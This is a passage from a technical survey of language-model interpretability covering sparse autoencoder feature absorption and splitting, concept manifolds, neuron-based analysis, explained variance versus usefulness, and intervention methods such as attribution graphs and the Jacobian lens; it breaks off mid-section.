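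The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a probe learned for S, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly on that word, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed component to spell the word.

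To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the general features missed entirely. They counted a case as absorption if one feature had a much larger effect on the answer than any other and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly detected. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

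This measure probably undercounts absorption, since it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the general feature stays weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token. Making the SAE less sparse does not solve the problem. Letter features in sparse SAEs tended to miss words they should have detected, while those in less sparse SAEs were more often active on the wrong words.

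Spelling is a convenient test because the right answers are known, but the argument applies to any general property with common special cases. A feature for deception could fail to activate on a familiar kind of lie that has its own feature. An auditor who watched only the general feature would then miss every lie of that kind.

### No dictionary size is canonical

If splitting and absorption both depend on size, there may be a right size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features for GPT-2, and two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

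Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. When features from a dictionary of 1,536 were added one at a time to a dictionary of 768, those with no close counterpart there (a cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to reduce the reconstruction error. Features with a close counterpart tended to increase it, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. One feature without a counterpart responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 where this feature was active and by 0.48 elsewhere. The smaller dictionary was clearly incomplete, but its size may not be the only reason, since two runs of the same size also miss some of each other's features.

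Larger dictionaries were less atomic. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, for the same reason that it favours absorption. But if the training data never included a green triangle, the larger dictionary might have no feature for it, whereas the smaller one could combine its green and triangle features. Extra sparsity can thus prevent the recombination that many philosophers expect of concepts.

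To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

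The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is only partial. Something with parts can still be a concept, since the classical theory builds concepts out of simpler ones. The stronger conclusion is that a dictionary's size determines whether "Einstein" is one unit or several, and neither choice is right for every purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

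### Concepts that need several dimensions

In the examples so far, each concept has had one direction, but some concepts need more. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) applied PCA to Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days of the week and found that the days formed a ring in calendar order. Colours, temperatures and years also formed curves or surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. These shapes matter to the model's behaviour. Gradually moving an activation from the average for one value to the average for the next smoothly changed the probabilities of related words.

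Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. An SAE with nonnegative feature strengths can rebuild every day exactly from four features, which point both ways along two perpendicular axes. Rotating these axes to any angle in the plane keeps the reconstruction exact and changes the total of the strengths by less than 1%. Seven features, one per day, also give an exact reconstruction, with only one feature active at a time. Many different dictionaries therefore describe the same circle about equally well.

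Bhalla and colleagues use the term capture for cases where a small, fixed group of features rebuilds the whole shape, as the four features do here. In tiling, each feature covers its own stretch of the shape, as the seven day features do. They tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Rebuilding a shape took many more features than the shape had dimensions, and the features partly duplicated one another. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

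Tiling also hides relations that are useful for inference. On the circle, "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day. A list of seven day features doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, although the angles between their directions still do. To recover such shapes, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by how often they were active together or excluded each other. In a test with days, colours and temperatures, this separated the three concepts, but grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not. They still consider the method an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

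They also argue that these shapes can explain why dictionaries differ between runs, since each run may produce a different valid description of the same shape. Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic experiment supports this, because their SAEs found the same plane but different directions within it. It is less clear that this explains most of the instability in real models, because the unstable features in GPT-2 often responded to fragments of spelling, which don't obviously belong to a ring or a scale.

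Even a single direction may not stand for a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Because this direction was trained to do so, the result doesn't show that ordinary SAE features behave this way, but it does mean that testing a feature at only one strength may miss some of its effects.

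### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs train several dictionaries of different sizes at once, with each smaller dictionary contained in the next larger one. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own features, so the smallest needs general features that cover all their instances.

The "lion" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with L" but not "lion". Without absorption, it rebuilds (1, 1) as (1, 0), a squared error of 1. With absorption, "starts with L" is inactive and the error is 2. Absorption still lowers the summed strengths by 0.59, but if the errors of both dictionaries count equally, full absorption lowers the total loss only when λ exceeds about 1.7, and a penalty that strong would shrink a feature of strength 1 almost to zero.

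Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2025, reported less absorption than in ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. Nesting can also cause its own distortion. If "lion" makes up a fifth of all L words, the single direction that best rebuilds those words tilts about 13 degrees from "starts with L" towards "lion". Researchers also choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the levels of generality partly reflect their choices. And nesting doesn't obviously help with rings. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among the five designs they tested, but they averaged the results, which therefore don't show whether nesting reduced the dilution they found.

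### Neurons as the units

The alternative is to study the network's own neurons without training a dictionary. Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and then expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". This would make many mixtures understandable, whereas superposition would make them arbitrary.

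Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. So a neuron can be interpretable even if it represents only part of a concept.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role.

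inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but an explanation of one token could still involve a very large number of them.

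In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

Using neurons as the units would remove one source of instability, the dictionary seed. The trained weights fix the neurons, so two researchers who study the same network get the same units. But this agreement is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the units are concepts.

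Network size affects how finely neurons divide concepts, much as dictionary size affects how finely dictionary features do. In the image models that Cammarata trained, a smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Descriptions of the same neurons can also vary. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job depends on how many weak activations are counted, and Tigges and colleagues note that what counts as one concept can be a matter of choice.

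The proposal also doesn't provide units for the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects something like superposition. Fixed weights guarantee the same neurons only within one network, and retraining it from another seed could produce different ones.

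## Why explaining variance differs from supporting inference

A layer's full set of neurons reproduces its activity exactly, so it explains all the variance. For clusters, components and dictionaries, explained variance is a standard measure of quality. The argument for treating it as a measure of usefulness too has two premises. The first is that a good representation preserves the data, since a system cannot reason from information it has lost. The second is that whatever varies most matters most. If both are true, the features that explain the most variance are the ones to reason with.

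The rectangle with corners (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) is a counterexample to the second premise. Suppose we want to predict whether a corner is at the top or the bottom. The first principal component, the horizontal axis, explains 99% of the variance, but it has the same value for the top and bottom corners on each side, so a prediction from it is right only half the time. The second component, the vertical axis, explains the remaining 1% and gives the correct answer every time.

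Variance also depends on the units. If the vertical coordinate was in metres and the horizontal one in centimetres, converting the vertical one to centimetres moves the corners to (±10, ±100). The vertical component now explains 99% of the variance, although the question is the same. A neural network can make a similar conversion by multiplying a small coordinate by a large weight in the next layer.

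The premise about preserving the data is safer, because an exact reconstruction must contain the answer, although it may not be in a convenient form. A dictionary made of the rectangle's diagonals rebuilds every corner exactly, but neither feature represents vertical position. Finding that position requires checking which diagonal is active and whether its strength is positive or negative. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan et al., 2025) discusses a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The results are correct, but the patterns in the encrypted numbers reveal very little about the calculation.

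### Regression on principal components

Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in principal component regression, which predicts an outcome y from the leading principal components of the data. The components are uncorrelated, so the share of the outcome's variance that a linear prediction explains is a simple sum:

R² = Σ corr(y, cⱼ)²

Here cⱼ is the value of component j. The component's own variance does not appear in the formula. For the rectangle, the two correlations are 0 and 1. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (1982), Ian Jolliffe called it a misconception that low-variance components are rarely useful, and gave real-data examples where they were important.

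Low-variance components still call for caution because their effects are harder to estimate from a small sample, even though low variance does not make those effects smaller. With n observations and noise of variance σ², the estimated coefficient of a component with eigenvalue λⱼ has variance σ²/(nλⱼ). In the rectangle, the coefficient for the vertical component therefore has a standard error ten times as large as the one for the horizontal component.

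The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, replaces variance with a target that depends on the question. It looks for a summary T of the data X that minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where I is the amount of information two variables share, Y is the answer, and β sets how much the answer counts. In the rectangle, recording left or right costs one bit and provides no information about the vertical position. Recording top or bottom also costs one bit but provides the whole answer. The drawback is that someone has to choose Y first.

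### Images that keep most of their variance

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested the variance argument on TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. They found the principal components of the pixels and made two filtered versions of the images. One kept only the highest-variance directions and the other only the lowest-variance ones. They then trained and tested an image classifier on each version. Accuracy was 45% with the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which held 20%. (The two sets overlapped slightly.)

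Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the top directions do carry considerable information. But the experiment shows that a representation can explain 90% of the variance and still omit much of the information needed for classification. A few directions hold most of the variance in natural images, so the bottom set contains many more directions than the top set. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a typical low-variance direction is more useful than a high-variance one.

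The size of the mismatch depends on the data. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification favoured similar representations, even when these had only a fifth as many dimensions as the images. The mismatch grew with realistic backgrounds, more categories and higher resolution. Balestriero and LeCun also derived an exact condition for linear models. The best K-dimensional representation is the same for reconstruction and classification only if the K main patterns of variation across the images are also the K main patterns across the labels. Real datasets never met this condition.

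Representations with the same reconstruction error can differ in how useful they are. On a dataset with ten categories, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in whether they were also trained using the labels. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90%.

A partial remedy is to hide patches of each image and train the autoencoder to fill them in. This improved the match with classification on some datasets, although the best patch size varied. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels instead provably makes no difference in the linear case.

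Much of the later work in self-supervised learning, where training targets come from the data instead of from labels, no longer trains networks to predict pixels. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, the network predicts its own representation of a hidden part of an image or video. This representation can leave out details that are impossible to predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from video this way.

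A network trained this way could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same representation. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents this by pushing the representations towards a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. When the variance is equal, it cannot be used to tell which directions matter.

### Equal use with unequal variance

Properties that a network uses equally can explain very different shares of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits. Each network had to report an easy property, the value of one digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists, but in the layer just before the output, the easy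 property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

The difference matters when a researcher simplifies a network's activations. With only the first two principal components, one network's outputs were still perfect for the easy property, but they were no better than chance for the hard one until at least four components were kept. A plot of only the first two components would show two distinct clusters, and someone looking at it could conclude that the network had learned only the easy property.

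Lampinen and colleagues also confirmed that the networks used the low-variance direction. Shifting activations along the direction for one property reversed the networks' answers about that property without affecting their answers about the other. The hard property needed a smaller shift.

Learning order explains part of the imbalance, because networks learn easy properties sooner. Training on the hard property first reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. Networks can also compute a hard property in several ways, which can spread its variance over more directions. The bias sometimes reverses. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, even though the networks learned colour faster. Because of such reversals, no standard correction is available.

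The same bias can distort comparisons between networks. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs may have the same bias, because their training minimises squared error and so favours whatever has high variance.

### Variance in language models

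In language models, a single direction can dominate the score. These models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions and at a few tokens, often including the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They split the unexplained share of the variance, U, into two parts:

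U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

Here w is the first component's share of the variance, U₁ is the unexplained share along that component, and U₂ is the unexplained share in all other directions. An SAE reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is only about 0.0011, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance even though it leaves 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

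Removing a small share of the variance in a model's activations can make its predictions much worse. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reduced GPT-2's activations to their leading principal components and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Keeping 8 of the 768 components preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 preserved about 99.9% of the variance but still raised perplexity to 145. The test used only 16 samples of text, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

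The high-variance directions were not the most important, more likely because of massive activations than because of differences in the network's sensitivity. A few tokens greatly increase the variance of a few directions, while most of the differences between ordinary tokens lie in other directions. Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the network's sensitivity to it, but sensitivity was roughly equal in all directions, so by this formula the high-variance directions should have been the most important.

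A high-variance direction can also have little effect on a model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the values along the highest-variance direction before layer 10 of GPT-2 with values from other texts, at every token except the first. This changed the model's output less than doing the same to any of the next 29 directions. Even so, an ordinary SAE had a group of 593 features that pointed partly away from this direction, compared with two in an SAE trained on the model's output. According to results that Shi and colleagues describe, the J-space part of a concept's representation can have a large effect on the output while holding only 6–7% of the variance.

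A high explained-variance score for a whole dictionary does not identify the features that matter for a particular task. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. An SAE with 1,024 features, trained on 2,000 of these prompts, explained 99.7% of the variance. The fifteen features that responded most selectively to particular names as the recipient explained 30.7%.

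With all fifteen of those features removed, the model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts, so the other features, or the parts of the network that the SAE did not cover, must also carry enough information to choose the name. Neither 99.7% nor 30.7% measures how much the model relies on a set of features.

### The case for reconstruction

The main advantage of reconstruction is that nobody has to choose a task in advance. A method designed only to tell whether a corner of the rectangle is at the top or the bottom can discard the horizontal coordinate, but a later task may require telling left from right. A dictionary that reconstructs both coordinates can be used for either task.

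Accurate reconstruction also limits how far the network's output can change. Suppose the later layers, f, never enlarge the difference between two activations by more than a factor of L. Then

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖

If the reconstruction is perfect, the output is unchanged. The bound is much less useful when L is large and the reconstruction error is not close to zero. For example, if a layer multiplies the vertical coordinate by 100, leaving out a vertical value of 1 causes an output error of 100.

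Balestriero and LeCun note that a large enough representation can include both the high-variance detail and what a later task needs. Whether a model learns both also depends on how long it is trained. In their experiments, autoencoders learned the high-variance directions of images first and the directions most useful for classification last. Stopping training when the reconstructed images look good may therefore be too early for the model to have learned what classification needs.

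Features trained for reconstruction can also carry much of the information a model uses, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests the stable ones mattered most. Delisle and Tan at first found that the most important features were less likely than random ones to have a match in another run. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2 and four other models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

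The first principal component was again the cause. A TopK SAE can rebuild it from several features that each point partly along it and partly in other directions, if the other parts cancel out. Different runs find different combinations. Removing one feature spoils the cancellation, which makes that feature look important.

Delisle and Tan solved this by removing the first component from the activations before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in other runs, up from between 4% and 39.5%. The SAE also disrupted the model's predictions up to 44% less. Reconstruction can therefore find features that are both important and repeatable, but a direction with extreme variance may need separate treatment.

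### Objectives based on later computation

Another solution is to choose features by their effect on later layers or on the final output, as several methods do.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a modified form of PCA. The method drops components with almost no variance and rescales the others to a variance of 1, which turns the rectangle into a square with corners at (±1, ±1). It then measures how strongly small changes in each direction affect the next layer across the whole dataset. Finally, it chooses new axes ordered by this effect and discards those with almost none. If the next layer depends only on the vertical coordinate, the method discards the horizontal axis.

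The method worked as intended in small networks. Across five networks that performed modular addition, a total of about 14 PCA features in the middle layer appeared irrelevant to later computation, compared with three for the new method. In a small image classifier, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. Setting the value along this direction correctly for each image raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

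In GPT-2, the resulting features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the connections between them were only slightly sparser. Like PCA, the method cannot separate features in superposition.

Braun and colleagues kept the oversized dictionary and changed the training objective. Their end-to-end SAE replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the network, and compares the new output ŷ with the original output y:

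minimise KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The network's own weights stay fixed. A second version adds a penalty for reconstruction errors in the layers after the SAE. At layer 6 of GPT-2, Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

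| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end versions needed at most about half as many active features, and automatic labels fit their features at least as well, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The basic end-to-end SAE also reconstructed the activations poorly, and activations in later layers still differed from the originals, so the network may have reached the same output through different computations.

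Its features also differed greatly between seeds. This makes sense if later layers ignore some directions. In the rectangle, when only the vertical coordinate affects the output, features pointing along (0, 1) and (5, 1) can produce identical outputs, so the training objective doesn't favor either one. Adding the penalty for errors in later layers made the features similar across seeds again and kept most of the gain in sparsity.

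Which features are important also depends on the output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports features that tracked the quality of a detector's readings. Removing or imposing these features did not change the model's estimate of direction. The researchers therefore used end-to-end dictionaries to look for features that did affect a chosen output. A dictionary trained this way may omit features that matter only for another output.

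Transcoders focus on one step of the computation. A transcoder receives the input x to a layer and predicts what the layer will compute from it:

minimise ‖M(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here M is the layer and T is the transcoder. Representing a direction that the layer ignores does not improve the prediction, so the features should describe what the layer does with its input. However, the squared error gives most weight to the high-variance parts of the layer's output.

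A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Ameisen and colleagues compared this design with a separate transcoder for each layer, using an 18-layer language model and about 10 million features in each version. Ameisen and colleagues traced the paths of influence from the model's input to its output and weighted them by strength. With separate transcoders, 37% of this influence passed only through features. The share rose to 61% with the cross-layer transcoder, and the other 39% passed at some point through errors in the transcoder's predictions.

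## Tests of whether features are used in reasoning

A probe can read a property from an activation even if the network never uses that property. If activations lie at the corners of a rectangle and the next layer uses only their vertical coordinate, a probe can still tell left from right every time, even though changing the horizontal coordinate would not affect anything the network does next. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

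### What an intervention can show

Consider how a model might work out the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. This is a two-hop question, because the model has to get from webs to spiders before it can get from spiders to eight. Suppose a researcher has found a direction v, of length 1, that seems to stand for "spider". Ablation removes this direction from the activation h, while steering adds a chosen amount α of some direction:

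ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v

steering: h′ = h + αv

If ablating the spider direction stops the model from answering 8, the model may have relied on that direction, but general damage to the activation could have the same effect. Steering towards "ant" is also ambiguous, because strong steering can make associated words more likely without any reasoning.

Swapping two features tests a more specific prediction. If the model takes its animal from this activation, exchanging the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in it should change the answer to 6. Neither direction represents the number 6, so the model must still carry out the second step. The same swap should also change the answers to other questions about the animal, such as how many main body parts it has.

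A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may have the same information elsewhere, as GPT-2 may have had when Munigety removed its name features. The effect of a direction also depends on the context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, approximate the effect of a small step along v as a product:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

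J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Jv is therefore the change in the scores per unit step along v. The vector r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. In the standard deviations σ and the correlation, each token is weighted by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is small if later layers barely respond to v. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5, but 0.01 when P is 0.0001. The third, alignment, is negative if the step favours the wrong tokens.

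Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. Interventions had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, an intervention could suppress the concept it targeted. In a typical context, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 of several thousand directions, and these varied with the context. Restricting probes to such directions improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but reduced accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3%. Two directions can therefore detect a concept almost equally well but differ greatly in how much they change the output. One failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses a direction.

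### From Dallas to Austin

The best evidence that unsupervised features take part in reasoning comes from attribution graphs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers prompted the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin without mentioning Texas.

To build a graph for this prompt, they used the features of a cross-layer transcoder in place of the layers that process each token separately. The features do not predict those layers' outputs perfectly, so the researchers added error terms to make up the difference. They also held attention, which moves information between tokens, fixed at its values for this prompt. One feature's direct contribution to another is then its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and the strongest contributions form the graph.

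Features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas. The Texas features and features for naming a capital then contributed to features that promote the word "Austin". A more direct path also linked Dallas to Austin, so the model did not rely entirely on the two-step route. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The model then answered Sacramento, as expected if it uses those features to identify which state the question is about.

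This is a success for unsupervised features, but the researchers assembled each step in the simplified graph by grouping features by hand, so "Texas" was not a single unit from the dictionary. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, a substantial share of the influence also passed through error terms, where nobody can interpret it. The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

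Because attention is held fixed, the graph also does not show why the model drew on one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to the graphs.

### Features that change how a model reasons

Other researchers have looked for single features, or small groups of them, that control a style of reasoning. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had it solve 500 maths problems and trained an SAE with 2,048 features, without labels, on its activations at the breaks between steps. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking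 (switching to a new approach) or neither. The researchers used these labels to find the features specific to reflection, then averaged those features into one direction.

On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the count of reflection steps was 90.5 without an intervention. Removing the activation's component along the reflection direction lowered the count to 73.6, while doubling the component raised it to 131.0. Changes 1.5 times as large lowered it to 58.6 and raised it to 166.9. Adjusting the component along the same direction also raised and lowered reflection on science questions and logic puzzles.

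The features affect what the model writes, but they may not affect how it reaches its conclusions. In one example, when asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, the model reflected two, four or six times, depending on the intervention, and gave the same correct answer each time. Zhang and colleagues also found features that made the model more confident. Using them reduced reflection on AIME25 from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9, but accuracy fell only from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem.

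The researchers took the features from the output of the final layer, where all that remains is to choose the next token, and changed the activation at the end of each step. The intervention could therefore affect later text only through the first token of the next step, for example by making "Wait" more or less likely. A model that has just written "Wait" tends to check its work, which may explain the result. The features are useful for controlling the length and style of an answer, but this is weak evidence that they represent reflection.

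### Features that respond to surface wording

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to the words that accompany it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they compared the activity of SAE features on written-out reasoning and on ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features that differed most. They then found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into the web text, which should not activate a feature that represents reasoning.

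Between 45% and 90% of the features responded. These figures include small effects and count the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the paper's main results, which cover 14 of the combinations, between 23% and 66% of the features showed large effects, meaning a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detected and to try to generate two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that left it almost inactive. None of the features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

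A persistent search might find counterexamples for many useful features, so it would help to know how often a feature known to track reasoning passes this test. The test also measures which text activates a feature, not whether the model uses it. A feature that misses some reasoning and responds to some other text could still affect later steps when it is active. The experiment does undermine the practice of labelling a feature "reasoning" because it is more active on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features.

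They also offer an explanation for the result. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue, such as "wait", represented with strength 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies from case to case and is spread evenly over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 along each, so its total squared length is the same as the cue's. A sparse code with λ = 0.4 reduces every strength by λ/2, or 0.2, and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, which is 64% of its squared length, but the rest keeps only about 1%. Sparsity can therefore favour the cue even if the dictionary contains every direction needed for a perfect reconstruction. Real reasoning may be less evenly spread, in which case the code could keep more of it.

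In a small steering test, separately strengthening each of the three highest-ranked features in one model reduced accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. These drops could mean that the features matter for reasoning, but they could equally mean that the intervention damaged the activations, so the test does not help determine whether the features respond to reasoning or to wording.

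### The Jacobian lens

If reconstruction and sparsity favour the wrong directions, an alternative is to choose directions by their effect on what the model says. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they compute an average Jacobian:

J̄ = average of ∂f(t′)/∂h(t)

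Here h(t) is the activation at token t in the chosen layer, and f(t′) is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h(t) affects f(t′), and J̄ is its average over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 text samples. Multiplying J̄ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to output "spider" immediately or later in the text.

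Averaging over passages separates a concept from its use in one context. Suppose a step in some direction always raises the score of "spider" by 3. In one passage it also raises the score of "eight" by 2, and in another it lowers that score by 2. On average, the step still raises the score of "spider" by 3 but leaves the score of "eight" unchanged.

This calculation does not reward reproducing the activation, so a direction gains no advantage by accounting for more of the variance. The method needs no labelled data, but it is less open-ended than an SAE because the vocabulary determines in advance which concepts it can name.

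Choosing directions by their effect also differs from predicting the model's output. The tuned lens, an older method, learns to predict the output from an earlier activation. On a question where the unstated step was Mars and the answer was red, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens was the worst at predicting the next token of the three methods Gurnee and colleagues compared. But on two-hop questions, ablating its direction for the unstated step changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other methods' directions.

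*J-Space* (2026) independently tested a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, and also found the unstated step. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens gave "spiders" as the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34. Decoding the activation directly with the model's final word scores did not bring up "spider" until after layer 26. The test did not include an intervention, so it shows only that the concept was readable.

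The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens directions can usually reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, can build with nonnegative strengths. The J-space part of an activation is its closest approximation in the J-space. Finding it is a form of sparse coding, but with a dictionary that the model's outputs have already fixed. In the middle layers, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

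### Swapping an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues swap two concepts by calculating how much of each concept's J-lens direction the activation contains and exchanging the two amounts. For example, if the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (5.6, 0.8, 7) consists of 5 units of spider, 1 unit of ant and a remainder of (0, 0, 7). After the swap, it consists of 1 unit of spider, 5 units of ant and the same remainder, which gives (4, 4, 7).

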